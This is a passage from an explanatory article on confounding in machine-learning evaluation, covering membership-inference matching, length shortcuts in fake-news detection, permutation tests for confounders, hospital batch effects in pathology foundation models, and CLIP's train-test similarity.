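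In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) returned to matching, using a family of models whose training data is public. They chose members and non-members with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality ratings. After this matching, a word-count baseline had an AUC within 0.02 of 0.5 in each of nine kinds of text. The best of 15 attacks that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.68. Nearly all of the success came from collections of maths problems written for training or testing. The more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on these collections and 0.59 on everything else.

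Shi and colleagues also tested the attacks on unmatched texts from seven of the nine kinds. Some AUCs rose and others fell, by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the simplest attack's AUC rose by 0.29, while the AUC of the attack that had been best on the matched texts fell by 0.31. Confounding can therefore make an attack look worse than it is, for example when the non-members are easier to predict.

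The 0.68 result may still include some confounding. Shi and colleagues removed non-members that shared too many 13-word sequences with the training data. Like the filter that spoiled the Pile's random split, this one applies only to non-members. Their baseline counts words, so it would miss differences in word order that a language model could detect. One could check this by running the same attacks on a similar model that had never seen any of the texts. An AUC above 0.5 would then have to come from differences between the member and non-member texts.

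### Length in fake-news and sarcasm detection

Sometimes a possible shortcut could be tested for with a single number per text, such as its word count. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) examined a collection of about 10,000 Urdu news articles in which fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. The real articles tend to be brief agency reports, while many of the fake ones come from misinformation sites that publish longer pieces.

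A multilingual language model trained on this collection classified 92.9% of its held-out articles correctly. Haroon then tested it on a second collection, where fake and real articles both average 160 to 170 words and about half are fake. The model labeled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake, for an accuracy of 50.1%. A model trained on the second collection and tested on the first was 77.3% accurate.

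Haroon concludes that the first model had learned to treat long articles as fake, which would explain why nearly all of its errors were in one direction. However, the collections also differ in their sources and topics, and Haroon did not run a baseline that uses only article length. Comparing average lengths is a poor substitute, because a few very long articles can account for much of the difference between the averages. In the first collection, the average length is 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the median is 39.

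Haroon repeated the training with every article cut to 50 words, and accuracy fell only slightly, to 92.2%. Length may still have mattered, because real articles shorter than 50 words kept their original length and many could still be recognised by it. Matching fake and real articles on length before training would have been a cleaner test.

The other experiments suggest that a collapse like this can happen without a length shortcut. Models trained on either of two English fake-news collections scored about 50% on the other. They read only the first 256 tokens of each article, so they could not see how long a typical article was (the average was 1,127 tokens in one collection and 558 in the other). Haroon suggests that one of the models had learned to recognise the publisher instead, because all the real articles in its training data came from Reuters.

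Haroon again blames length for the reported failure of a sarcasm classifier trained on tweets and tested on longer forum posts. But sarcastic and sincere tweets had almost the same average length, 13.8 and 13.7 words, so the training data gave little basis for associating length with sarcasm. Haroon also describes the experiment inconsistently, in one place as a repeated collapse and in another as unfinished because of a technical error.

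## Permutation tests on brain scans and Parkinson's recordings

If evaluators have recorded a suspected nuisance variable for every test case, they can use a permutation test to check whether a classifier depends on it, without building a new test set. Suppose the variable is the scanner used for each image. The null hypothesis is that predictions and scanner are unrelated. An evaluator measures how strongly the two are related, then shuffles the list of scanners among the images many times and measures again after each shuffle. Shuffling breaks any real relation, so any relation that remains is due to chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the relation was at least as strong as in the real data. If that happens in 3 of 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is 0.003 and chance is a poor explanation for the relation in the real data.

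This simple version would wrongly detect confounding in a classifier that doesn't use the scanner to make its predictions. In the two-scanner collection, 90% of the images from scanner A show disease, compared with 10% of those from scanner B. The disease reader, which is right 80% of the time on either scanner, flags 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the images from A and 26% of those from B. Its predictions are strongly related to the scanner only because disease is more common in the images from A.

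### Two null hypotheses

Spisak's remedy is to hold one variable fixed while testing the relation between the other two. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, proposes two such tests, and calls any variable under suspicion a confounder, including scanners:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Disease reader | Scanner reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial confounder test | Given the true label, predictions are independent of the confounder (no confounding bias) | True: it flags 80% of sick patients on either scanner | False: it flags every sick patient on A and none on B |
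| Full confounder test | Given the confounder, predictions are independent of the true label (nothing but confounding) | False: on each scanner it flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy | True: on each scanner it gives everyone the same answer |

A small p-value is therefore bad news in the partial test and good news in the full test.

If the partial test's null hypothesis is true, the classifier is equally accurate on both scanners among the sick, and also among the healthy. Pairing scanners and diagnoses differently could not change its score, so the confounding bias is zero. But the bias can also be zero when the null hypothesis is false. On the balanced test set, the scanner reader still depends entirely on the scanner, and the partial test would detect this, but its score of 50% contains no confounding bias because the scanner no longer predicts the diagnosis. The partial test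 detects dependence on a nuisance variable, and this dependence biases a score only if the variable is also associated with the label.

### Conditional permutation

For the partial test, the shuffled confounder has to keep its relation to the true label. With only two diagnoses, an evaluator could shuffle the scanners separately among the sick and the healthy. This doesn't work for a label like an intelligence score, because few people have exactly the same score. Spisak instead uses conditional permutation, a method by Berrett and colleagues. It models how the confounder depends on the label and favours shuffles that are probable under this model.

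In practice, an algorithm repeatedly pairs up cases at random and decides whether to swap their confounder values. The odds of a swap depend on how probable the model makes each case's confounder value, given its label:

odds of a swap = probability of the two values after swapping / probability of the two values as they are

Suppose one case is a sick patient from scanner A and the other is a healthy patient from scanner B. Swapping their scanners would create two unusual pairings of diagnosis and scanner, so the odds of a swap are (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9), or 1 to 81. The odds are 81 to 1 for a sick patient from B and a healthy one from A, and even for two patients with the same diagnosis. After many rounds, about 90% of the sick patients still have scanner A, but which of them have it no longer depends on the predictions.

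The test then compares the real and shuffled confounders by R², the share of variance that one variable explains in another. It uses only the true labels, the predictions and the confounder values, so it doesn't require retraining the classifier. Researchers can also apply it to a trained model on new data, where more potential confounders may have been recorded.

A useful test of conditional independence has to assume something about the data, because Shah and Peters proved that a test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate for every possible distribution cannot have useful power to detect dependence. Spisak's tests assume a model of how the confounder and the label are related, but nothing about the distribution of the predictions, which is often unusual. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) describes a different compromise, in which the shuffle ignores the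 confounder and the test refits its own regression models to the shuffled data. One such test has the correct false-alarm rate in large samples, provided that the refitting is stable.

Spisak checked the false-alarm rate on simulated data without confounding, where a test at the usual threshold of 0.05 should give a false alarm 5% of the time. Partial rank correlation, a common alternative to the partial confounder test, gave too many false alarms when the relationships were slightly curved or the distributions slightly non-normal. The partial confounder test had the expected rate except when the data were extremely skewed.

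Its power, the chance of detecting confounding that is really there, depends heavily on sample size. These are the detection rates from the study's preprint, Spisak (2021), *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, with ranges because the simulations varied how strongly the label was related to the other two variables:

| Variance in predictions due to the confounder | 50 cases | 100 cases | 500 cases | 1,000 cases |
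|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4% | 7–44% | 17–54% | 84–100% | 94–100% |
| About 12% | 38–84% | 75–98% | 100% | 100% |
| About 25% | 82–99% | 96–100% | 100% | 100% |

With 100 cases or fewer, a large p-value is weak evidence that a model is free of confounding.

### Intelligence and autism

Spisak applied the partial test to models that make predictions from brain connectivity, meaning how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. One model predicted the fluid intelligence (reasoning ability) of 999 healthy people. The suspected confounders were age and the phase of the study in which each person was scanned. Another model predicted which of 866 people had an autism diagnosis. Its suspected confounders were the imaging centre and head movement in the scanner.

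Spisak also tested two standard corrections. Feature regression predicts each brain measurement from the confounder and keeps only what is left over. ComBat, originally a method for gene-expression data, adjusts the measurements to remove differences between batches. The partial test gave these p-values:

| Prediction and suspected confounder | No correction | Feature regression | ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|
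| Intelligence, phase of study | < 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Intelligence, age | < 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Autism, imaging centre | < 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.009 |
| Autism, head movement | < 0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

All the uncorrected models depended on the suspected confounders. The uncorrected autism predictions were more closely related to the imaging centre (R² of 0.169) than to the diagnosis (0.126), although centre and diagnosis were only weakly related (0.019). ComBat reduced the relation between predictions and centre to 0.05, but the test still detected it.

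The p-values of 1.0 are also odd. They mean practically every shuffled confounder was at least as closely related to the predictions as the real one. Feature regression had removed even the relation expected by chance, and possibly some of the relation that arises through the label. The test is sensitive only to relations stronger than expected, so it can't detect a correction that removes too much.

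In the preprint, the full test gave p-values below 0.0001 for all the uncorrected models and all those corrected with ComBat, so none of them had learned only the confounder. Correcting for the centre raised the AUC for autism from 0.71 to 0.75. Correcting for head movement lowered it to 0.69 or 0.70. This correction may have removed a shortcut, but it may also have removed real evidence of autism, since autism can affect how people move.

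### Shuffling labels within age groups

An older method shuffles the labels instead of the confounder. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) applies it to mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease record themselves on their own phones. The task was to detect the disease from 30 seconds of walking. Participants without the disease were usually younger, and age affects how people walk, so a classifier could do well by recognising older people.

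In a restricted permutation, researchers shuffle the diagnoses only among people with the same value of the confounder. Chaibub Neto and colleagues used six groups, defined by sex and three age ranges. They shuffled senior women's diagnoses only among senior women, for example, so the disease remained more common among older people. They then retrained the classifier on the shuffled training labels, tested it on the shuffled test labels, and repeated the process many times. They took the average AUC as a measure of how much the algorithm had learned from age and sex.

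The real AUC was above 0.81, and the average after shuffling was around 0.7. The estimated "unconfounded" AUC was about 0.66. It was calculated by subtracting the shuffled average from the real AUC, rescaling the difference because AUCs from restricted and ordinary shuffles vary by different amounts, and adding 0.5.

They also used the method to check corrections for confounding. After they matched participants by age and sex, the shuffled average fell to about 0.5, as it should if the groups no longer predict the diagnosis. Weighting the participants instead of matching them also lowered the average, but clear signs of confounding remained, probably because the formula for the weights did not fit the real relation between age and disease.

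The choice of age groups matters because people in a wide group still differ in age. With two groups, the shuffled average was much lower than with three, so the method missed some of the confounding. Four groups gave a slightly higher average than three, and five made no further difference. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) studies this kind of test, including adaptive ways of dividing a confounder into bins.

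### What survives the shuffle

Restricted permutation has a more serious problem, which an example with two scanners and fixed predictions shows. If we shuffle the diagnoses among the images from A, and separately among those from B, the scanner reader still scores 90%, because 90% of the labels on A are still positive and 90% of those on B are still negative. The unchanged score is correct, since the scanner reader's whole score came from the scanner.

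The disease reader scores 69% on the shuffled labels, although it should score 50% because none of its original score came from the scanner. It flags 74% of the images from A, where 90% of the shuffled labels are positive, so it agrees with them in 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 69% of cases. The same holds on B. Its predictions reflect the real disease, which is associated with the scanner, which is in turn associated with the shuffled labels. The method would therefore wrongly attribute to the scanner 19 of the 30 points by which the disease reader beats guessing.

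Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, found this error in their own earlier method. They consider a linear model in which d is the effect of the disease on a measurement, s is the effect of the confounder on the measurement, and r is the strength of the link between confounder and disease. With all variables on a standard scale,

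real covariance of measurement and label = d + s·r

average covariance after restricted shuffling = s·r + d·r²

Confounding contributes only s·r. The extra term, d·r², comes from the disease itself and is zero only if the measurement contains no direct sign of the disease or the confounder is unrelated to the disease.

The formula reproduces the scanner example if each variable is coded as −1 or +1 and the measurement is the classifier's output. The accuracy is then (1 + covariance) / 2, and r is 0.8. For the scanner reader, s is 1 and d is 0, so the covariance is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. For the disease reader, s is 0 and d is 0.6, so the covariance is 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384 and the accuracy is 69.2%.

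The paper's theorem covers any confounder with discrete levels, but its proof is slightly less general. The proof assumes that if the measurement and the shuffled label are unrelated within each level, their partial covariance is zero. This is true when there are only two levels, or when the average measurement or the average label changes linearly across the levels. It can fail with three equally large age groups if both averages are high in the youngest and oldest groups and low in the middle one. Neither the measurement nor the label then covaries with age, so the formula predicts zero covariance between them after shuffling, even though they still rise and fall together across the groups. The objection still holds because the scanner example needs only two levels.

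Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu (2019), in *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems*, found the same problem in a simulation that included retraining. The average AUC after shuffling should have stayed at 0.5 because their suspected confounder had no influence on the inputs, but the AUC rose steadily as they strengthened the link between this variable and the label, until the test gave a false positive for confounding.

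Retraining also makes the result ambiguous, because a classifier trained on the shuffled labels may learn to use any scanner marks in the images even if the original classifier relied on signs of disease. The shuffled average then shows how much the algorithm could learn from the confounder, which may be more than the original classifier learned. For both reasons, the 0.66 for the walking data is probably too low.

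The shuffle is still useful for testing whether an algorithm has learned anything about the disease beyond the confounder, the question that Spisak's full test addresses. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) also uses it for this test, which only requires the real score to clearly exceed the shuffled ones. The objection is to using the shuffled average as a measure of confounding, as some recent work does. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, use restricted permutation to quantify confounding bias and decide which variables to correct for. They rightly object to correcting for every available variable, but this measure can make a harmless variable look harmful if it is associated with the diagnosis.

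### Checking a causal diagram

As a replacement, Chaibub Neto and colleagues draw a diagram of the assumed causes and test whether the data show the independences it implies. In the Parkinson's diagram, age affects both the disease and walking, and the disease affects walking. They test five relations: those between each pair of predictions, diagnosis and age, that between predictions and diagnosis given age, and that between predictions and age given diagnosis. Which one should disappear depends on the situation:

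| Situation | Relation that should disappear |
|---|---|
| Classifier uses both disease and age | None |
| Classifier uses only age | Predictions and diagnosis, given age |
| Correction has removed age from the measurements | Predictions and age, given diagnosis |
| Matching or weighting has separated age from diagnosis | Age and diagnosis |

They tried this on 3,944 mPower participants, with 30 random splits into training and test data. Without correction, all five relations were present. After matching, only the relation between age and diagnosis disappeared, as intended. Weighting seemed to work when judged by rank correlation, but a test that also detects curved relations still showed an association between age and diagnosis in every split.

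Feature regression failed completely, although the AUC was higher than without any correction. The four measurements previously least useful to the classifier became the four most useful. At least one of them could take only two values, such as 0 and 1. Subtracting a straight line fitted to age turns each 0 into a number that depends on the person's exact age. The result has no correlation with age overall, but a flexible classifier can infer age from it. *Confound-leakage* warns of this danger more generally and advises researchers to investigate whenever a correction improves performance. That advice would also apply to Spisak's corrected models, most of which improved. Those models were linear, so they were less able to exploit such patterns, and the partial test found remaining bias in only one.

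The diagram approach avoids the false attribution in the scanner example, because the disease reader's predictions are independent of the scanner once the diagnosis is known. However, the researchers must already know the correct diagram, and the tests show only whether a relation exists, not how much of the AUC it accounts for.

### The same person in training and test data

Phone studies often collect many recordings from each person. If researchers split the recordings at random, the same people appear in both training and test data, and a classifier can succeed by recognising them. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate this with four people who always walk at the same speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to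 the disease here, and a classifier tested on a person who wasn't in its training data would be right about half the time. But if it is trained on nine recordings from each person, it can match the tenth to the right person and score 100%.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, call this identity confounding and measure it with another kind of shuffle. They exchange diagnoses between people but give all of one person's recordings the same new diagnosis. Unlike restricted permutation, this shuffle leaves no systematic link between the disease and the new labels, so a retrained classifier can no longer learn the disease, but it can still learn which voice goes with which label.

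With voice recordings from 22 mPower participants, the AUC after shuffling the diagnoses averaged 0.95. The AUC with the real diagnoses was in the middle of the shuffled results, so there was no evidence that the classifier had learned anything about Parkinson's. With finger tapping, the real AUC was higher than most of the shuffled ones, which suggests that the classifier had also learned something about the disease. Shuffled scores were lower in larger groups, where individuals are harder to recognise. The researchers had matched these participants by age and included only men, but this does not stop a classifier from recognising a voice.

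The problem is common. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a review by Saeb and colleagues in which 28 of 62 studies with repeated measurements had split their data by recording. The problem also occurs outside Parkinson's research, as in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, where classifiers trained on such a split correctly identified every individual from their movements.

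Despite its name, identity confounding behaves like statistical bias if the score is meant to estimate accuracy on new people. Keeping each person's recordings entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set removes it without new data, while adding recordings from the same people would not. Some researchers object that splitting by person gives scores that are too low, because a few people cannot represent a varied population. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also found signs of this. They recommend recruiting more people, which is right if the classifier is meant for people outside the training data.

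### Significance and size

A p-value depends on both the strength of a relation and the amount of data. Spisak's uncorrected models all had p-values below 0.0001, but the R² between predictions and confounder ranged from 0.034 for predicted intelligence and age to 0.169 for predicted autism and imaging centre.

Suppose that a classifier for the two-scanner collection flags images from A slightly too often. It flags 81% of the sick and 21% of the healthy on A, but 79% and 19% on B. Its accuracy is 80.8% on the original test set and 80% on the balanced one, so the confounding bias is 0.8 points. With 100,000 images, the partial test would typically give a p-value far below 0.0001. If the classifier instead flagged 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy on A, and 70% and 10% on B, the bias would be 8 points, but with only 100 images the test would usually fail to detect it.

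This matters for the full test too. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (Raimondo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of 28,088 people to predict seven sleep traits, such as insomnia and snoring. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.59. By the partial test, the best models all depended on age and sex, except those that predicted whether someone was a morning or an evening person. By the full test, none of the models depended on age and sex alone (p ≤ 0.001).

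That result may not mean that the scans contain useful information about sleep, because models that Raimondo and colleagues trained on age and sex alone did about as well for most traits. These models did better than the scan models at predicting daytime naps and how easily people get up, and worse at predicting sleep duration. With thousands of people, a test can reject the hypothesis that confounding explains all of a model's performance even if the scans contribute very little. But similar scores don't prove that the models used the same information. Comparing a model trained on age and sex with one trained on age, sex and scans would show more directly what the scans add.

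Ferrari and colleagues' Confounding Index is meant to measure the size of a confounder's effect on a classifier. They train the classifier repeatedly, increasing the association between the label and the suspected confounder from none to complete. Each time, they calculate its AUC on two test sets, one that pairs labels with confounder values in the same way as the training data and one that reverses the pairing. The index is the average gap between the two AUCs over all strengths of association. They repeat the procedure with the opposite pairing in training and normally take the larger result. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 is the maximum.

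The index is valid only if other influential variables are balanced and the AUC rises steadily on the matching test set and falls steadily on the reversed one. It measures how easily a variable can mislead an algorithm, regardless of the association in the original data. This helps researchers decide which variables to worry about, but it does not measure how much of a particular score came from confounding.

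## Retraining on altered data to test a suspected confounder

Calculating the Confounding Index requires retraining a classifier many times, which is slow for a large network. Researchers who study tissue slides can avoid most of this work. They usually start from a pathology foundation model, a large network already trained on huge numbers of microscope images. The network converts each image into a list of numbers called features. Researchers leave the network unchanged, or "frozen", and train only a simple classifier on the features, for example to distinguish tumours from normal tissue.

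Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in different ways, and traces of these differences end up in the features that models extract from the images. Jonah Kömen and others built a public benchmark called PathoROB to measure the consequences, using about 100,000 small images, or patches, from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, the features of 20 foundation models predicted a patch's hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. One classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

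### Strengthening the link step by step

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, had tried an early version of the design on lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals, Radboud and Utrecht. They trained classifiers on four sets of 30,000 patches. In every set, half the patches showed a tumour and half came from each hospital, but the pairing of hospital and diagnosis differed:

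| Radboud patches with a tumour | Utrecht patches with a tumour | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 67% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 83% | 17% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 |

Cramér's V measures how strongly two categorical variables are associated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (each value of one variable goes with a single value of the other, if both have the same number of values). The formula is

V = √(χ² / (n · (k − 1)))

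where n is the number of cases and k is the number of categories of whichever variable has fewer. To get χ², take the difference between the observed count for each combination and the count expected under independence, square it, divide it by the expected count, and add up the results. In the second row, independence would put 7,500 patches in each of the four combinations, but the real counts are 10,000 or 5,000. Each combination contributes 2,500² / 7,500, or about 833, so χ² is about 3,333 and V is √(3,333 / 30,000), or 0.33. The two-scanner collection described earlier has a V of 0.8.

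Accuracy fell from over 90% after training with V = 0 to below chance with V = 1. Stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of all patches to a common standard, reduced this drop, but accuracy at V = 1 was still below chance.

Scores below chance were possible because all the tumours in the test set came from Utrecht and all the normal patches from Radboud, the reverse of the training data. PathoROB uses balanced test sets, on which a classifier that predicts from the hospital alone would score 50%, like the scanner-only classifier described earlier.

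Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, applied the PathoROB protocol to 20 models that process patches and extended it to four models that process whole slides, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, Radboud and Karolinska. For these four models, they increased V from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 400 slides for training and validation each time, and averaged the results over 20 random samples.

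The total number of slides, the share with cancer and the share from each hospital stay the same throughout. If researchers instead created the association by deleting one hospital's cancer slides, the classifier would train on fewer slides overall and fewer with cancer. Either change could lower its accuracy even if it learned no shortcut.

However, the number of slides with an unusual pairing still falls as V rises. At V = 0.8, only about 40 of the 400 slides show cancer from the "healthy" hospital or healthy tissue from the "cancer" hospital. With 4,000 slides there would be about 400, and the classifier might learn to rely more on the tissue. The loss at a given V could therefore shrink with more training data of the same kind, and repeating the test with larger training sets would show by how much. At V = 1, more data would not help, because hospital and diagnosis match on every slide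 and the classifier has no examples that separate them.

### From a curve to a single number

Let a(V) be a classifier's balanced accuracy after training at a given V. PathoROB summarises the results with the average performance drop:

APD = (1/S) · Σ [a(V) / a(0) − 1]

The sum runs over the S values of V above 0. An APD of −10% means accuracy was on average a tenth lower than after training without the association.

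Grisi and colleagues object that this measure can treat very different failures as equal. Suppose one classifier falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and another from 0.95 to 0.792, when guessing gives 0.50. Both lose about 16.7% of their original accuracy, but the first has lost all of its advantage over guessing and the second only about 35% of it. Their alternative therefore divides by the advantage over guessing, where c is the accuracy of guessing:

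g(V) = (a(V) − a(0)) / (a(0) − c)

The normalised integrated performance degradation, or nIPD, is the area under g between V = 0 and V = 1. These are the results for the four whole-slide models. The second column shows how accurately a slide's nearest neighbours, the slides with the most similar features, reveal its hospital:

| Model | Hospital recognised | Median margin | nIPD, same hospitals | nIPD, outside slides |
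|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOZY | 99.5% | −0.02 | −6.5% | +4.8% |
| PRISM | 98.7% | 0.26 | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| TITAN | 100.0% | −0.30 | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 99.5% | −0.41 | −24.5% | −10.7% |

Averaged over all strengths of association, Prov-GigaPath's classifier lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing when tested on balanced data from the same hospitals, while MOOZY's lost about a fifteenth. MOOZY's training data included slides from the same public collection, which may have helped it.

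The newer measure has its own weakness when a classifier starts close to chance, because it divides by the starting accuracy above chance. On the outside slides, Prov-GigaPath's balanced accuracy was only 0.548 even without any association in training. Its APD of −1.2% doesn't reflect how little accuracy above chance it had to lose. The newer measure does, but with 324 test slides the standard error of the starting accuracy is up to 2.8 points, more than half of the 4.8 points it divides by. The resulting −10.7% is therefore very imprecise, and so is any comparison with TITAN's −12.6%.

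### What predicts the loss

All four models made the hospital almost perfectly recognisable, but their losses differed greatly. The presence of hospital information in the features is therefore a poor guide to how much a classifier will use it. Kömen and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that newer models generally revealed the hospital more clearly than older ones, but classifiers built on them were slightly more robust to moderate associations.

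The margin in the table compares the influence of hospital and diagnosis on the features. For each slide, let S be the average distance to the five nearest slides with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and D the average distance to the five nearest slides with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. Then

margin = (D − S) / (D + S)

A positive margin means that a shared diagnosis brings slides closer together than a shared hospital does. Among the 20 patch models, the median margin on the lymph-node images ranged from 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH to −0.44 for Hibou-L. Every model had some patches with negative margins, which made up 9% of the total for GenBio-PathFM and 99% for Hibou-L.

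Models with higher margins lost less accuracy in the graded test. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was between 0.88 and 0.93 on three datasets. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traced classification errors to images of other classes from the same hospital, which may explain this pattern.

PathoROB's own robustness index summarises the features by counting neighbours instead of measuring distances. Among each patch's k nearest neighbours, it compares the number with the same diagnosis from another hospital to the number with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. On the lymph-node images k was 11, but the first neighbour of either kind typically ranked about 149th. Only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the index, depending on the model, so different models were scored on different patches.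 Grisi and colleagues removed this problem by measuring the same images differently, so it is a statistical one. It had little effect on the index's ranking of the models, which correlated at 0.95 with the ranking by margin.

In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), fine-tuning raised the index for every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. The index describes only the features, so graded retraining would test more directly whether classifiers built on the fine-tuned models rely less on which hospital an image came from.

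### Same hospitals or new ones

Robustness can be measured on a balanced test set from the hospitals that supplied the training data. The scanners and stains in the test images also appear in the training data, and the test images stay the same while V rises in training. Only the pairing changes, so it must be the cause of any fall in accuracy.

The result at a new hospital also depends on how its images look. Suppose a classifier has learned to call everything from scanner A cancer and everything from scanner B healthy. If the new hospital's scanner resembles A, the classifier will flag every patient, and if it resembles B, it will flag none. If the new images fall in between, hospital marks may hardly affect the classifier's answers, which may then depend mainly on signs of disease. The classifier can also do badly because the new hospital prepares tissue in a way that was absent from the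 training data, which would lower accuracy even after balanced training. The correlation between margin and loss was accordingly weaker on outside data, at 0.64 to 0.85. MOOZY's classifier even improved on outside data as the association in training grew, which would be hard to explain if the outside test measured only shortcut use.

A classifier still needs outside tests before anyone uses it at a new hospital. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* found that cross-validation on a mixture of sources can hide large drops in performance at unseen centres and on unseen scanners. In distinguishing several kinds of tissue, Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 lost the most performance, and Virchow2 was among the most robust. Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 also had two of the lowest margins in the July study, so the two kinds of test agree on these models.

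Scores on the balanced test sets contain no confounding bias, so the drop measures susceptibility, which is how much worse a classifier becomes when its training data are confounded to a chosen degree. Like the Confounding Index, the drop does not show how much of a published accuracy came from hospital marks. Estimating that would require knowing V in the published study's own data and assuming that its classifier and hospitals behave like those in the benchmark. "Hospital" also combines differences in scanner, stain and patients, and the test cannot identify which of them the classifier used.

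### CLIP and the sketches in its training data

In the hospital experiments, researchers knew the nuisance variable and could set its association with the label. Researchers studying the image-text model CLIP first had to find out whether the confounder they suspected had any effect.

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a goldfish", without further training. It did unusually well on altered versions of ImageNet, including ImageNet-Sketch (sketches of ImageNet's classes) and ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions). Networks trained on ImageNet's photographs do much worse on these tests.

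CLIP might have generalised well because it had learned to recognise objects regardless of style, or because its training data already contained images very like the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a public collection similar to CLIP's training data. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates, but 35% of those without similar training images.

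That difference does not prove that the similar images helped. Common objects, for example, may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have close matches on the internet. The researchers therefore removed the similar images and retrained CLIP from scratch.

They measured the similarity of two images by comparing their features in another CLIP model. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar. If the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch was above 0.6. They started from about 200 million LAION images, with redundant ones already removed, and added ImageNet's training images. After the deletions, the training data were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's training set is.

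| Images removed from training | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points. The smaller training set is unlikely to explain this drop, because halving LAION-400M by removing redundant images had lowered accuracy by less than one point. So the similar images helped CLIP, but not very much. The retrained CLIP still classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly, compared with about 14% expected from a network trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy.

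Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close similarity could not explain most of CLIP's advantage, and their experiment supports this. They also suggested that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features, but the experiment did not test this. CLIP might instead have benefited from training on other images in the same style as the test images. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure would delete very similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of cats, tattoos and less similar dogs. The researchers acknowledged this and noted that removing a whole style would require a classifier that could recognise it.

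### Removing a whole style

A year later, several of the same researchers built that classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural (mostly photographs), renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images classified as natural or as renditions would be classified correctly. Most images met neither threshold, so the counts of natural images and renditions are lower bounds.

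At least 7.9% of the 200 million images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet's training set. After the 2023 deletions, the figure was still at least 6.4%. By these counts, the earlier experiment had removed only about a quarter of the renditions.

The researchers then trained new copies of CLIP on 57 million images each. One training set contained only images classified as natural. For two others, they replaced some of these with renditions, and a fourth was a random sample of LAION. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. The accuracies below are averages over several such cleaned test sets:

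| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on natural images. The training set stayed the same size, as in the hospital experiments, so the gain must come from what the images showed. Unlike the natural-only set, the random sample also includes many ambiguous images, such as collages, which may explain part of its advantage of about 22 points on renditions.

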